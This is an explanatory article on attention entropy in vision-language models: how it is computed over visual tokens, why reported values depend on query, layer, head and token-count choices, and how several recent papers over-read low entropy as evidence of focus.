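# Attention entropy as a measure of focus in vision-language models, and where it misleads

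## What does attention entropy measure in a model that reads images and text?

Attention entropy measures how widely a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, spreads its attention over its input. A transformer combines information from different positions using weights that add up to one. The entropy of those weights is low when a few positions hold nearly all the weight and high when many positions share it. In vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and usually answer in text, researchers compute attention entropy over the parts of an image. They use it to argue that a model attends to an image sharply or diffusely, that training has made the model more focused, or that one of its answers deserves trust. Whether entropy can support such claims depends first on which weights are included, and papers differ on this even when they use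 the same terms.

### From an image to visual tokens

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. In text, a token stands for a word or part of a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which turns images into tokens too. It cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a second vector that encodes position. The number of tokens N is the area of the image in pixels divided by the area of one patch.

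A VLM passes the output of an image encoder of this sort through a connecting module to a language model. Vo (2026), in the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, treats these three parts as the common design of modern VLMs. The connecting module can be very simple. In LLaVA, an early open VLM, it is a single learned matrix that gives each image feature the same length as the language model's word vectors (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

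Alibaba's Qwen models also shorten the sequence at this point. The encoder described in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a small network then merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one visual token. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in its successor, Qwen3-VL, which uses 16-pixel patches.

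A visual token corresponds only loosely to one patch of the image. The encoder's attention layers mix in information from other patches before the language model receives the token, and the language model's layers usually change it further. In Qwen3-VL, features from three depths of the encoder are also added to the visual tokens in the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A token that receives attention may therefore carry content from parts of the image other than the patch it started from.

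### Queries, keys, heads and layers

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention that most VLMs still use. Every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token it may draw on, and divides each result by the square root of the key's length, which keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function then turns the scores s into weights a:

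$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a model compares the query of a word in a question with the keys of four image patches and gets scores of 1.95, 0, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 7, 1, 1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

Each layer of a transformer runs several such computations in parallel. Each computation is called an attention head and has its own learned matrices, so it produces its own weights. The layer combines the outputs of its heads, processes the result further and passes it to the next layer. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each of six layers. The large version of the Vision Transformer has 16 heads in each of 24 layers, so each patch in an image has 384 sets of weights, each with its own entropy.

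Models that write text usually add a mask that stops each position from attending to later ones, so each query is computed only from its own position and those before it.

### Where the image and the text meet

VLMs combine visual and text tokens in one of two main ways. The older design uses separate cross-attention layers, in which the queries come from one kind of token and the keys and values from the other. Vo credits two early models, ViLBERT and LXMERT, with popularizing it. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) represented each image by 36 detected objects and ran cross-attention from words to objects and from objects to words.

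*Flamingo* (2022) describes a model that feeds images into a frozen language model through cross-attention. A module called a resampler first condenses any number of image features into 64 vectors, each of which can draw on the whole picture. Attention entropy over these vectors therefore measures how widely attention is spread across learned summaries, which does not translate directly into how widely it is spread across the image.

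In a cross-attention layer of this kind, the softmax runs over visual tokens alone. The resulting attention matrix has one row per word and one column per visual token, and each row sums to one.

The other design places the visual tokens in the language model's input, next to the words, and leaves the rest to ordinary self-attention. LLaVA and the Qwen-VL models work this way. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, describe it as the dominant approach, although they also found that plain cross-attention, trained in an identical setting, came within a few percent of it on most benchmarks. In their notation, a text token $x_T$ that follows an image of N tokens $y$ inserted after position K attends in the two designs to

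$$\text{insertion: } x_1 \ldots x_K \; y_1 \ldots y_N \; x_{K+1} \ldots x_T \qquad\quad \text{cross-attention: } y_1 \ldots y_N$$

An insertion-type model has no cross-attention matrix. In each head, each text position has a single row of weights covering the instructions, the image, the question and whatever the model has written so far. In papers on LLaVA or Qwen-VL, "cross-modal attention" means the visual part of these rows. The visual entries add up to less than one because text tokens receive some of the weight, and authors usually rescale them to sum to one before computing anything else.

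The softmax divides every exponentiated score in a row by the same total. Dividing the visual weights by their own sum cancels that total, so the rescaled row is what the head would have produced from the same scores if the softmax had left out the text tokens. It therefore resembles a row from a cross-attention layer. In the insertion design, however, the share of attention that went to the image can also be measured, whereas in a cross-attention layer that share is always one, and how much visual information reaches the text depends on other things, such as the gates that Flamingo places on its cross-attention.

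### The formulas

Let $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ be the weights that one query in one head gives to the N visual tokens. The visual attention mass M is their sum, and p is the rescaled distribution:

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i}{M}$$

Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LoopVL*, a study of a VLM that runs the same layers several times over, define both quantities in this way and report them separately, since rescaling hides how much attention the image gets. The attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of p:

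$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base 2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token with zero weight adds nothing to H. *DICA* (2026) shows that H is 0 if one token receives all the attention and log N, its maximum, if all N tokens share it equally. This maximum grows with N.

Three other quantities follow from H and N:

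$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\log N}, \qquad D = \log N - H, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}$$

Normalised entropy, $H_{\text{norm}}$, runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of tokens. The entropy deficit D gives the distance from a uniform spread in nats. Writing it out shows that it equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between p and the uniform distribution:

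$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{1/N} = \sum_i p_i \log p_i + \log N = \log N - H$$

*From Saliency to Discriminability* (2026) uses entropy to decide which visual tokens a model can drop. Its measure is $1 - H_{\text{norm}}$, the deficit $\log N - H$ divided by $\log N$, which it describes as the normalised information gain over a uniform prior.

The effective number of tokens, $N_{\text{eff}}$, is the exponential of the entropy H. If k tokens share the attention equally and the rest get none, H is log k and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is k. For an uneven distribution, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy.

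For the four patches with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250 and each of the others 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, for a total of about 0.94 nats. The maximum for four tokens is log 4, or 1.386, so the normalised entropy is about 0.68 and the deficit about 0.45 nats. The effective number of tokens is about 2.6, even though one patch holds 70 per cent of the weight, because small weights contribute disproportionately to entropy. Here the three minor patches hold 30 per cent of the attention but account for almost three quarters of the entropy.

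Many different distributions have the same value of H. Weights of 0.466, 0.466, 0.034 and 0.034 also give about 0.94 nats, but two patches dominate equally instead of one. *DICA* interprets falling entropy as a sign that a model is narrowing its attention from the whole scene to an object. That interpretation fits the two extremes, but between them, entropy alone does not distinguish one dominant patch with a little weight on each of the others from two dominant patches with almost no weight elsewhere.

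Entropy also does not depend on where the tokens lie. Shuffling the four weights among the patches leaves H unchanged, whether the two strongest patches end up side by side or in opposite corners. A head with low entropy may be attending to an immediate neighbour or to a single patch far away. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, therefore pair entropy with the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, which distinguishes the two cases. The "normalised spatial entropy" used by Qian and colleagues does not depend on position either, despite its name, because it is the patch entropy above divided by log N.

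### What a reported value depends on

Attention entropy depends on the choice of query, keys, layer, heads and rescaling, and changing any of these can change the result for the same model and image.

Attention entropy describes the attention of whichever token is used as the query. Under the usual causal mask, the attention of a token that comes before the question cannot depend on the question. When the image comes first, this applies to every visual token. Qian and colleagues use the tokens of a reference answer as queries. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, use the position from which the model is generating its current word.

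*Balancing Saliency and Coverage* (2026) computes attention entropy in the image encoder rather than the language model. It uses the second-to-last attention layer, with a special summary token called CLS as the query. The entropy therefore describes how the encoder summarises the image before any question is introduced. Some encoders, including the one in Qwen2.5-VL, have no CLS token, so the paper uses the average attention over all patches instead, which gives a different quantity under the same name.

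The choice of keys can matter just as much. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) computes entropy over all pairs of tokens, including text, and divides the total by the square of the sequence length. Each row of weights sums to one, so the result is the average row entropy divided by the number of tokens. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, it cannot exceed about 0.007 nats, even when attention is uniform. It therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a value of 0.94 from a single rescaled row.

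*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which studies reasoning in language models, lists four versions of entropy for robustness checks: raw, normalised, restricted to the k largest weights, and restricted to the first 256 positions. In the four-patch example, keeping only the two largest weights and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers H from 0.94 to 0.38 nats.

Attention entropy varies widely between layers of the same model. In *From Saliency to Discriminability*, normalised entropy is high and roughly constant in the early layers, falls to a low point near layer 29 and partly recovers towards the end. The profile was almost identical on two collections of captioned photographs, with a correlation of 0.9993. This suggests that a layer's average entropy depends more on the model than on the picture, although both collections contain everyday scenes and the agreement might be weaker on charts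 or scanned pages. In LoopVL, 32 stored layers run 128 times in total for each input, so the same layer has several entropies, and a reported value has to specify the pass as well as the layer.

In some recent models, most layers have no attention entropy. Qwen3.5 takes in visual tokens in the way described above, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains, but three out of every four of its layers are Gated DeltaNet layers. According to *TokenGate* (2026), these layers replace the softmax with a running summary of fixed size, so they have no attention weights. Qwen's model card for the 9-billion-parameter version lists 32 layers in eight blocks of four, which leaves eight layers where entropy can be computed. The architecture described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) keeps the same ratio.

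Entropy measured in such a model could in principle miss most of the visual processing, but one experiment suggests that the full-attention layers carry much of it. In *Just MLPs* (2026), erasing the image's contribution to the running summaries of all 24 Gated DeltaNet layers of a hybrid model lowered performance only a little. Blocking text tokens from attending to visual tokens in just two full-attention layers (11 and 15, counting from zero) lowered scores substantially on two visual question-answering benchmarks. A single test on two benchmarks doesn't show which full-attention layers matter in other hybrids.

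To get one entropy value from several attention heads, one can compute each head's entropy and average the results, which gives the per-head entropy, or average the heads' weights into one map and compute the entropy of that map. The two methods generally give different values.

The last choice is whether to rescale. Li and colleagues average the heads and then apply the entropy formula directly to the visual weights, which add up to M and not to one. Substituting $a_i = M p_i$ shows what this computes:

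$$-\sum_i a_i \log a_i = M H - M \log M$$

The unrescaled sum depends on both how attention is spread over the image and how much attention the image receives. If the image in the four-patch example receives 20 per cent of the total attention, the raw weights are 0.14, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, and the sum is 0.51. If the image's share doubles to 40 per cent and the pattern stays the same, the sum rises to 0.74. A reader who took the sum as a measure of dispersion would conclude that attention had spread out, when only the image's share had increased. For a fixed pattern, a larger share raises the sum whenever H is above 1 nat, as it will be for most images of several hundred tokens.

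The table sets out the choices in five of these works.

| Work | Query | Keys | Heads | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | tokens of a reference answer | visual tokens | entropy per head, then averaged | rescaled, divided by log N |
| Li and colleagues | current position in the answer | visual tokens | weights averaged first | not rescaled |
| Santiago Toledo and Martínez | every image patch | image patches | entropy per head | rescaled, divided by log N |
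| *Balancing Saliency and Coverage* | CLS token of the image encoder | visual tokens | weights averaged first | rescaled, in nats |
| *What do vision-language models see in the context?* | all tokens | all tokens | weights averaged over heads and examples first | divided by the squared sequence length |

### Attention entropy and output entropy

Another quantity goes by the name of entropy in the same literature. After its last layer, a language model assigns a probability q(w) to every entry w in its vocabulary as the possible next token. The entropy of those probabilities measures how undecided the model is about what to write:

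$$E = -\sum_{w} q(w) \log q(w)$$

*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) notes that work on language models often uses this kind of uncertainty to detect hallucinations, which are outputs that the input does not support. The paper proposes a measure based on attention instead. Li and colleagues compute both entropies and give them separate symbols.

Attention entropy and output entropy apply the same formula to different distributions. Attention entropy measures how widely one head in one layer spreads its attention over the input, so each generated word has hundreds of values. Output entropy measures how widely the final prediction is spread over the vocabulary, which gives one value per word. The two also have different maximums, about 12.4 nats for output entropy with Qwen3.5's vocabulary of 248,320 entries and 6.9 nats for attention over 1,024 visual tokens.

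Attention entropy and output entropy don't determine each other. A head may place nearly all its visual attention on one object while the model splits its probability between "cup" and "mug", which gives low attention entropy and high output entropy. Halfway through a fixed phrase, the next word may be almost certain while attention is spread over the whole image, which gives high attention entropy and low output entropy. The two may still rise and fall together in practice, but establishing that requires measuring both. A statement such as "entropy fell during training" can refer to either one, depending on whether the sum runs over visual tokens or vocabulary entries.

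## What has low or high entropy been taken to show?

### From translation to images

Researchers measured attention entropy on text before they measured it on images. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, studied German-to-English translation systems built from recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. For each English word, they computed the entropy of the system's attention over the German words. They also had 508 sentences in which people had marked which German words each English word translates, so they could check whether the attention fell on the marked words.

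For nouns, attention had low entropy, and the lower the entropy, the more closely attention matched the human markings. Verbs had higher entropy, and their attention departed from the markings by almost twice as much. Yet the system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, and for verbs, entropy had little correlation with prediction error. Ghader and Monz concluded that translating a verb correctly requires information from several parts of the sentence. Their evidence is correlational, but it shows that wide attention is not a fault in itself.

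In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) computed the average entropy of each of the 144 attention heads in BERT, an early transformer language model, over 1,000 passages of up to 128 tokens. Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, attended so broadly that they typically gave no word more than 10 per cent of their attention. In the last layer, attention from the CLS token had an entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as attention spread evenly over about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues found this unsurprising, because BERT's training used that token to judge whether two passages belonged together, which requires looking at the whole input.

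Clark and colleagues also found a reason to be careful with low entropy. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention went to the separator tokens that mark the end of each passage, and gradients indicated that changing this attention would barely affect the output. They suggested that a head attends to separators when its function does not apply. One head, for example, linked direct objects to their verbs, but for words other than nouns it mostly attended to a separator. A head that puts 90 per cent of its attention on two separators and spreads the rest evenly over 126 other tokens has an entropy of 1.43 nats, or about four effective tokens. It looks highly focused, but it may be contributing almost nothing. Later researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

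Early studies of models that combine images and text mostly relied on measures other than entropy. *Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) examined LXMERT and UNITER, a model that processes image regions and words in one sequence. In UNITER, the CLS token gave more total attention to the words than to the image. The study also counted a head as connecting image and text if at least one image region gave more than half of its attention to the text. Only 15 per cent of UNITER's heads met this condition for most image-caption pairs. Both measures capture attention mass, so a head that gives 60 per cent of its attention to the text gets the same result whether it spreads that share over every word or puts it all on one.

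Aflalo, Liu and colleagues (2022) built *VL-InterpreT*, a visualisation tool that ranks heads by their mean attention between image and text. It can also check where the attention falls by correlating a head's attention map for a person mentioned in the text with that person's outline in the image. In the model they examined, the correlation averaged less than 0.1 in the early layers and more than 0.5 in the middle and later ones. A head that spread its attention evenly over a person's whole body would score well on this test and still have fairly high entropy.

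Recent work on VLMs uses entropy more often, frequently to support claims about where a model attends. Aflalo and colleagues had measured this directly. Some researchers also treat high entropy as a warning that an answer may be wrong, or use entropy to compare how several VLMs handle example images in a prompt.

### Entropy as evidence that training made a model more focused

*LaViT* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to imitate the attention of the 32-billion-parameter version, its teacher. Before answering, the trained model produces four vectors that do not correspond to words. One part of the training loss pushes the last vector's attention towards a map of the teacher's attention that keeps only the eight strongest patches. Another part trains the vectors to reproduce the teacher's internal representation of the image.

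Wu and colleagues measured entropy on Relative Depth, a task from the BLINK benchmark that asks which of two marked points is closer to the camera. They also counted "salient" patches, those with more than 1.5 times the average weight.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean H (nats) | Standard deviation of H | Effective tokens, exp(mean H) | Salient patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 61.29 | 4.870 | 0.216 | 130 | 53.8 |
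| 3B fine-tuned on text answers only | 70.16 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| 3B trained with LaViT | 78.23 | 4.686 | 0.204 | 108 | 47.3 |
| 32B teacher | 75.81 | 4.284 | 0.787 | 73 | 39.9 |

Wu and colleagues conclude from the fall in entropy that training moved the model from a "diffuse" to a "focused" mode, in which it ignores background and concentrates on the regions that matter for the task. The measurements support a modest narrowing of attention, but they don't show which regions gained it. Entropy fell by 0.184 nats, a little under a third of the gap to the teacher, and the attention still covers the equivalent of 108 equally weighted tokens. The teacher's entropy also varies widely between questions. The range within one standard deviation of its mean corresponds to 33 to 159 effective tokens, so on some questions its attention was probably wider than the small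 model's average before training.

The training loss is a simpler explanation for the fall. A map with only eight patches has an entropy of at most log 8, or 2.08 nats. Training a model's attention towards such a map will usually lower the entropy of that attention, wherever the eight patches are. The lower entropy is therefore a sign that the loss had an effect, but not independent evidence that the model learned to find the marked points.

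It is also unclear how much of the improvement in accuracy came from the narrower attention. When Wu and colleagues removed the attention part of the loss and kept the rest, the model still scored 75.00 per cent, which is four fewer questions correct out of 124 than with the full method. Fine-tuning on text answers alone produced more than half of the total gain, and measuring that model's entropy would show whether ordinary fine-tuning also narrows attention. Comparing the models doesn't support a link between lower entropy and accuracy either, since the trained 3B model was more accurate than its teacher despite having higher entropy.

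Wu and colleagues also claim, from the same measurements, that the trained model's attention is steadier than the teacher's. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for the number of salient patches was 0.392 for the teacher and 0.102 for the trained model. They attribute the difference to training on only the strongest patches, which they say filters out noise. But most of the difference existed before training, when the small model's coefficient was already 0.191. Its coefficient for entropy was 0.044 both before and after training.

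The paper's best evidence about location is the share of visual attention that falls inside annotated target regions. On 1,000 questions, the teacher's share was 18.8 per cent when it answered correctly and 9.2 per cent when it answered incorrectly. This directly measures whether attention reaches the relevant part of the image, although larger targets will tend to receive more attention and may also make questions easier. Measuring this share in the small model before and after training would test the claim about relevant regions much better than entropy can.

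*LaViT* treats low entropy as a result of good training, while *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses it to justify a training method. The method, Lavender, was developed by researchers at AstraZeneca and Google DeepMind and trains a VLM's attention to resemble that of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Each model produces an attention map over the image for each word, and the training loss includes the squared difference between the two maps. The researchers assume that an ideal attention distribution exists, and argue that Stable Diffusion is closer to it because its attention is "more concentrated (lower entropy)". They support this with entropy measurements and attention maps, beginning with OpenFlamingo, an open model based on Flamingo's design.

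Attention with lower entropy can be further from the ideal. Suppose an object covers two of four patches, and the ideal attention gives half of the weight to each of the two. A uniform spread over all four patches has a squared distance of 0.25 from this ideal. Putting all the weight on one of the object's patches gives a distance of 0.5, and putting it all on a background patch gives 1.5. Both concentrated distributions have zero entropy but are further from the ideal than the uniform one, which has the highest entropy possible. The argument therefore needs separate evidence that the generator's attention is concentrated in the right places. The example maps suggest that it is, but then the evidence comes from the maps, and the entropy adds little.

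The two entropies are also hard to compare because the models compute attention in opposite directions. In Stable Diffusion, each image position is a query, and the softmax runs over the words of the prompt. A word's map collects the weights it receives from all the positions, and these don't sum to one unless they are rescaled. In a VLM, the word is the query, and the softmax runs over the visual tokens. Some of the difference in entropy could come from this reversal. OpenFlamingo also shares the problem noted earlier for Flamingo, that its visual tokens are learned summaries of the picture.

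Lavender improved performance by up to 70 per cent on OpenFlamingo and up to 30 per cent on Llama 3.2-11B, a larger VLM from Meta. These gains are a good reason to use the generator's maps as a training target, but they do not show that the maps are useful because of their low entropy, since the maps also contain information about which region belongs to which word. Training on maps from the wrong images could separate the two explanations, because those maps would have similar entropy but highlight the wrong regions.

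Qian and colleagues avoid many of these difficulties by comparing two cycles of processing within the same model, LoopVL. The model has two stacks of 16 layers, L and H. In each cycle it runs L three times and then H once, and it completes two cycles before answering. The image, the number of visual tokens and the learned weights are the same in both cycles. On 32 examples, mean normalised entropy was lower in the second cycle at the end of each L run and at the end of H, although it rose and fell between these points.

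Qian and colleagues also report the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all tokens receive equal attention and approaches 1 when a single token receives all of it. The mean Gini rose from 0.405 in the last layer of the first cycle to 0.858 in the first layer of the second. If k of N tokens shared the attention equally, the coefficient would be 1 − k/N, so the rise is comparable to going from attention shared equally among 60 per cent of the tokens to attention shared equally among 14 per cent. They call this shift a "Visual Aha Moment". It also appeared in two further models they trained from scratch, one with a different route for the training gradients and one without the mechanism that feeds the original image features back in at the start of each cycle.

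Part of that jump may have nothing to do with the new cycle, because the two values come from different layers. The first cycle ends with the last layer of H, and the second begins with the first layer of L, which has its own weights. Entropy differs between layers in ordinary models too. Comparing the same layer, the last layer of H, at the end of each cycle is better. That comparison also shows lower entropy and a higher Gini coefficient, so the change is in the same direction.

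"Aha" suggests that the model has found the evidence it needs, but concentrated attention alone can't establish that. Qian and colleagues note that a high Gini coefficient does not distinguish attention sinks from tokens that matter to the answer, and that attention can become more concentrated within the image while the image's total share falls. In eight selected examples, they looked for patches that rose from the bottom half of the attention ranking in the first cycle to the top quarter in the second. Some of these patches were inside the annotated target and others were outside it. Qian and colleagues do not claim that the examples show how often patches rise in this way or that the rise improves accuracy.

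An intervention gives firmer evidence that the second cycle matters. When Qian and colleagues kept the visual tokens' internal states fixed during that cycle, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks tested. This shows that the model benefits from continuing to process the image, but it doesn't isolate the effect of concentrating attention, because freezing the states also changes much else.

### Entropy as a way to choose which map to show

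Researchers also use entropy to choose the attention maps they publish. *V-GIFT* (2026) describes a method that adds a small share of visual puzzles to a VLM's training data, such as identifying the angle of a rotated image. A model cannot solve these from the text alone. To illustrate the effect, the paper shows attention maps for two counting questions, one about table lamps and one about televisions, and describes the attention of the model trained with the puzzles as "more focused and better localized" than the baseline's.

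The maps show attention from the last token of the question to the visual tokens. The developers chose to display the layer whose attention weights had the lowest entropy, reasoning that this layer has the strongest focus, and averaged the maps of all its heads.

This procedure selects for maps that look sharp. The model, LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model, has 32 layers. The lowest of 32 entropies will be well below the typical one in almost any model, even one that uses images badly. A sharp map chosen this way is therefore weak evidence of how the model attends to images in general.

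Applying the same rule to both models makes the comparison fairer but not conclusive. The lowest-entropy layer may differ between the two models, in which case the maps differ partly because they come from different layers. Training could also sharpen attention in the selected layer while leaving the other 31 unchanged or making them more diffuse. Or the selected layer may be one whose heads attend mostly to an attention sink, as many of BERT's did. That does not seem to have happened in the two published examples, where the trained model's attention falls on the lamp and the television. The developers describe these examples as random samples, which is better than choosing the most flattering ones, but two examples are few for a benchmark of 1,438 questions.

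A more informative figure would show the same layer for both models, chosen using other images, alongside the entropy of every layer. The same concern applies when researchers choose individual heads by spatial entropy, which they compute over connected regions of the attention map.

The case for *V-GIFT* rests on other results, and these maps only illustrate what better use of images might look like. For the model in the figure, accuracy on the benchmark that supplied the examples rose from 55.9 to 58.5 per cent. A separate measure of how much the image influences the model's output rose from 0.124 to 0.137 on that benchmark, but hardly changed on another, from 0.1426 to 0.1430. With a newer model, the developers also tested whether extra training alone could explain the gains. Adding 3 per cent more ordinary data left the average score almost unchanged, at 65.6 against 65.7, while adding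 3 per cent of visual puzzles raised it to 66.9. These results are reasonable evidence that the puzzles help models use images.

### Sharpness as an explanation for why a method works

Juanico, Atienza and Go, in *Interpretable Open-Vocabulary Referring Object Detection with Reverse Contrast Attention*, a 2025 workshop paper at the computer vision conference ICCV, use the sharpness of attention to explain why their method helps some VLMs and not others. The method changes a model's final layer, without further training, so that the model draws more accurate boxes around the objects named in a prompt. The idea is to favour attention weights near a middle value m over very large and very small ones. One version of their formula replaces each weight $a_i$ with

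$$a'_i = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda\,|a_i - m|}$$

and rescales the results to sum to one. They set λ to 1. They then argue that this amounts to putting a floor under the layer's output values, so that anything below a threshold rises to the threshold.

The formula spreads attention more evenly, although Juanico and colleagues describe the effect as sharpening the model's focus. Weights lie between 0 and 1, so every $a'_i$ lies between 0.5 and 1. After rescaling, no token can have more than twice the weight of another, which puts the entropy within 0.06 nats of its maximum. Elsewhere they describe the new attention more accurately as "more equalized". If the formula represents what the method does, its success would be a case of models improving when their attention becomes more diffuse.

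The method improved 11 of the 15 VLMs on which it was tested, using 2,064 image-prompt pairs. The abstract links the method's effectiveness to attention sharpness and to the stage at which a model combines image and text. The paper examines the link with sharpness in three models, by counting the output components that fall below the threshold for each image and correlating this count with m, its measure of sharpness. In the paper's account, sharper attention should go with fewer such components, and the method should help where this relationship holds.

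| Model | Change in detection score | Correlation (r) | Variance shared (r²) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +26.6% | −0.09 | 0.8% | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | +18.0% | −0.73 | 53% | −13 |
| WeThink | −5.5% | −0.02, not significant | 0.04% | −1.5 |

Juanico and colleagues measure sharpness with m, the mean cross-head maximum of the attention weights, rather than with entropy. Even for a single head, the largest weight and the entropy can give conflicting results, as in the earlier four-patch example. Combining heads weakens the relationship further. If m is the average, over N tokens, of the largest weight that any head gives to each token, it equals 1/N both when every head spreads its attention evenly and when all the heads put all their attention on the same token. On that reading, m depends on both how sharply each head concentrates and whether the heads concentrate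 on different tokens.

The correlations give little support to the explanation. Juanico and colleagues describe the first two as moderately negative, which is fair for DeepSeek-VL2 but not for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correlation of −0.09 is statistically significant with 2,064 data points, but sharpness accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the count. Qwen2.5-VL-7B nevertheless improved the most of the three models, even though its correlation is much closer to that of WeThink, a further-trained version of the same model that got worse, than to that of DeepSeek-VL2.

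A component counts as low below −1.5 in two of the models and below −13 in the third, so the counts are not comparable across all three, and the strong correlation in DeepSeek-VL2 might depend on where its threshold lies. The correlations also compare images within one model, so even a strong correlation in every model would not settle the claim about why some models benefit and others don't.

The experiment shows only that the method improved detection in most of the models and that, in one of them, images with a higher m had fewer low output values. Testing whether sharpness predicts the benefit would require measuring sharpness the same way in all 15 models before applying the method, then comparing it with the change in each model's scores.

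## How does the number of tokens change the entropy?

Attention entropies from different models are not comparable, even when computed with the same formula, because the maximum entropy depends on the number of visual tokens. For N tokens the maximum is log N, and N differs almost a hundredfold between common designs.

### The ceiling in real designs

Some VLMs compress every image into a small, fixed number of vectors. BLIP-2, an open VLM that Salesforce released in 2023, uses a module called a Q-Former to produce 32 vectors, and Flamingo's resampler produces 64. The LLaVA models keep one token per patch. The original LLaVA turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 tokens, according to *ERASE* (2026), which proposes a way to drop redundant tokens. *AgilePruner* (2026), another paper on dropping tokens, lists 576 tokens for LLaVA-1.5 and 2,880 for LLaVA-NeXT, a later version that processes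 a large image as several crops.

In Qwen-VL models, the number of tokens N grows with the area of the image. For recent models that accept high resolutions, *ERASE* estimates about 3,000 tokens for a 2K image and 16,000 for a 4K image.

| Design | Visual tokens N | Ceiling log N (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Former in BLIP-2 | 32 | 3.47 |
| Flamingo | 64 | 4.16 |
| LLaVA | 256 | 5.55 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 6.36 |
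| Qwen3-VL, 896 × 896 pixels | 784 | 6.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 896 × 896 pixels | 1,024 | 6.93 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 2,880 | 7.97 |
| Recent high-resolution model, 4K image | about 16,000 | 9.68 |

An entropy of 4.16 nats means that attention is spread evenly over all 64 tokens in Flamingo, but in LLaVA-NeXT it is equivalent to even attention over only 64 of 2,880 tokens, or about 2 per cent.

Small differences in N matter too. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL use different patch sizes, so their entropy ceilings for the same picture differ by 0.27 nats. That is more than the whole 0.184-nat fall in *LaViT*. *LaViT* compared one model before and after training, so the ceiling stayed the same, but a difference of that size between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL could come from patch size alone.

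In a Qwen-VL model, the maximum entropy also varies between images. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of image tokens, which raises the maximum by log 4, or 1.39 nats. Any link between raw entropy and wrong answers across photographs such as those in the TextVQA benchmark could therefore partly reflect image size.

Comparing images is safer when N is fixed. *AgilePruner* reports a correlation of 0.63 between attention entropy and effective rank, which measures how varied an image's features are, across the MME benchmark. It then tests a rule that compares each image's entropy with an average computed once on LLaVA's training images. Such an average applies only at the token count where it was computed. Most images in a 2,880-token model would look complex if compared with an average from a 576-token model.

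### The same scores spread over more tokens

Normalised entropy has the same range for every model, but its value still depends on N. A simple model of attention scores shows why. Suppose a head's scores $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ for the visual tokens are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. (The mean makes no difference, since adding a constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged.) With $Z = \sum_j e^{x_j}$, the softmax gives $\log p_i = x_i - \log Z$, and so

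$$H = \log Z - \sum_i p_i x_i$$

When N is large, Z is close to N times the average of $e^x$, which for this distribution is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The first term is then about log N + σ²/2. The second term is an average of the scores in which high scores count for more. Weighting a normal distribution by $e^x$ moves its mean from 0 to σ² and leaves its shape alone, so this term is about σ². Together:

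$$H \approx \log N + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} - \sigma^2 = \log N - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

The entropy deficit is σ²/2 and does not depend on N. Normalised entropy is 1 − σ²/(2 log N), which creeps towards 1 as tokens are added. With σ = 1.5:

| N | H (nats) | Normalised entropy | Deficit (nats) | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.03 | 0.73 | 1.125 | 21 |
| 576 | 5.23 | 0.82 | 1.125 | 187 |
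| 2,880 | 6.84 | 0.86 | 1.125 | 935 |

The scores follow the same distribution in all three rows, and the effective number of tokens is always 32 per cent of N. A researcher who looked only at normalised entropy would conclude that the 2,880-token model attends more diffusely. The approximation is rough at N = 64, because a sample that small usually contains none of the rare, very high scores. The true normalised entropy there is nearer 0.77, but it still rises with N.

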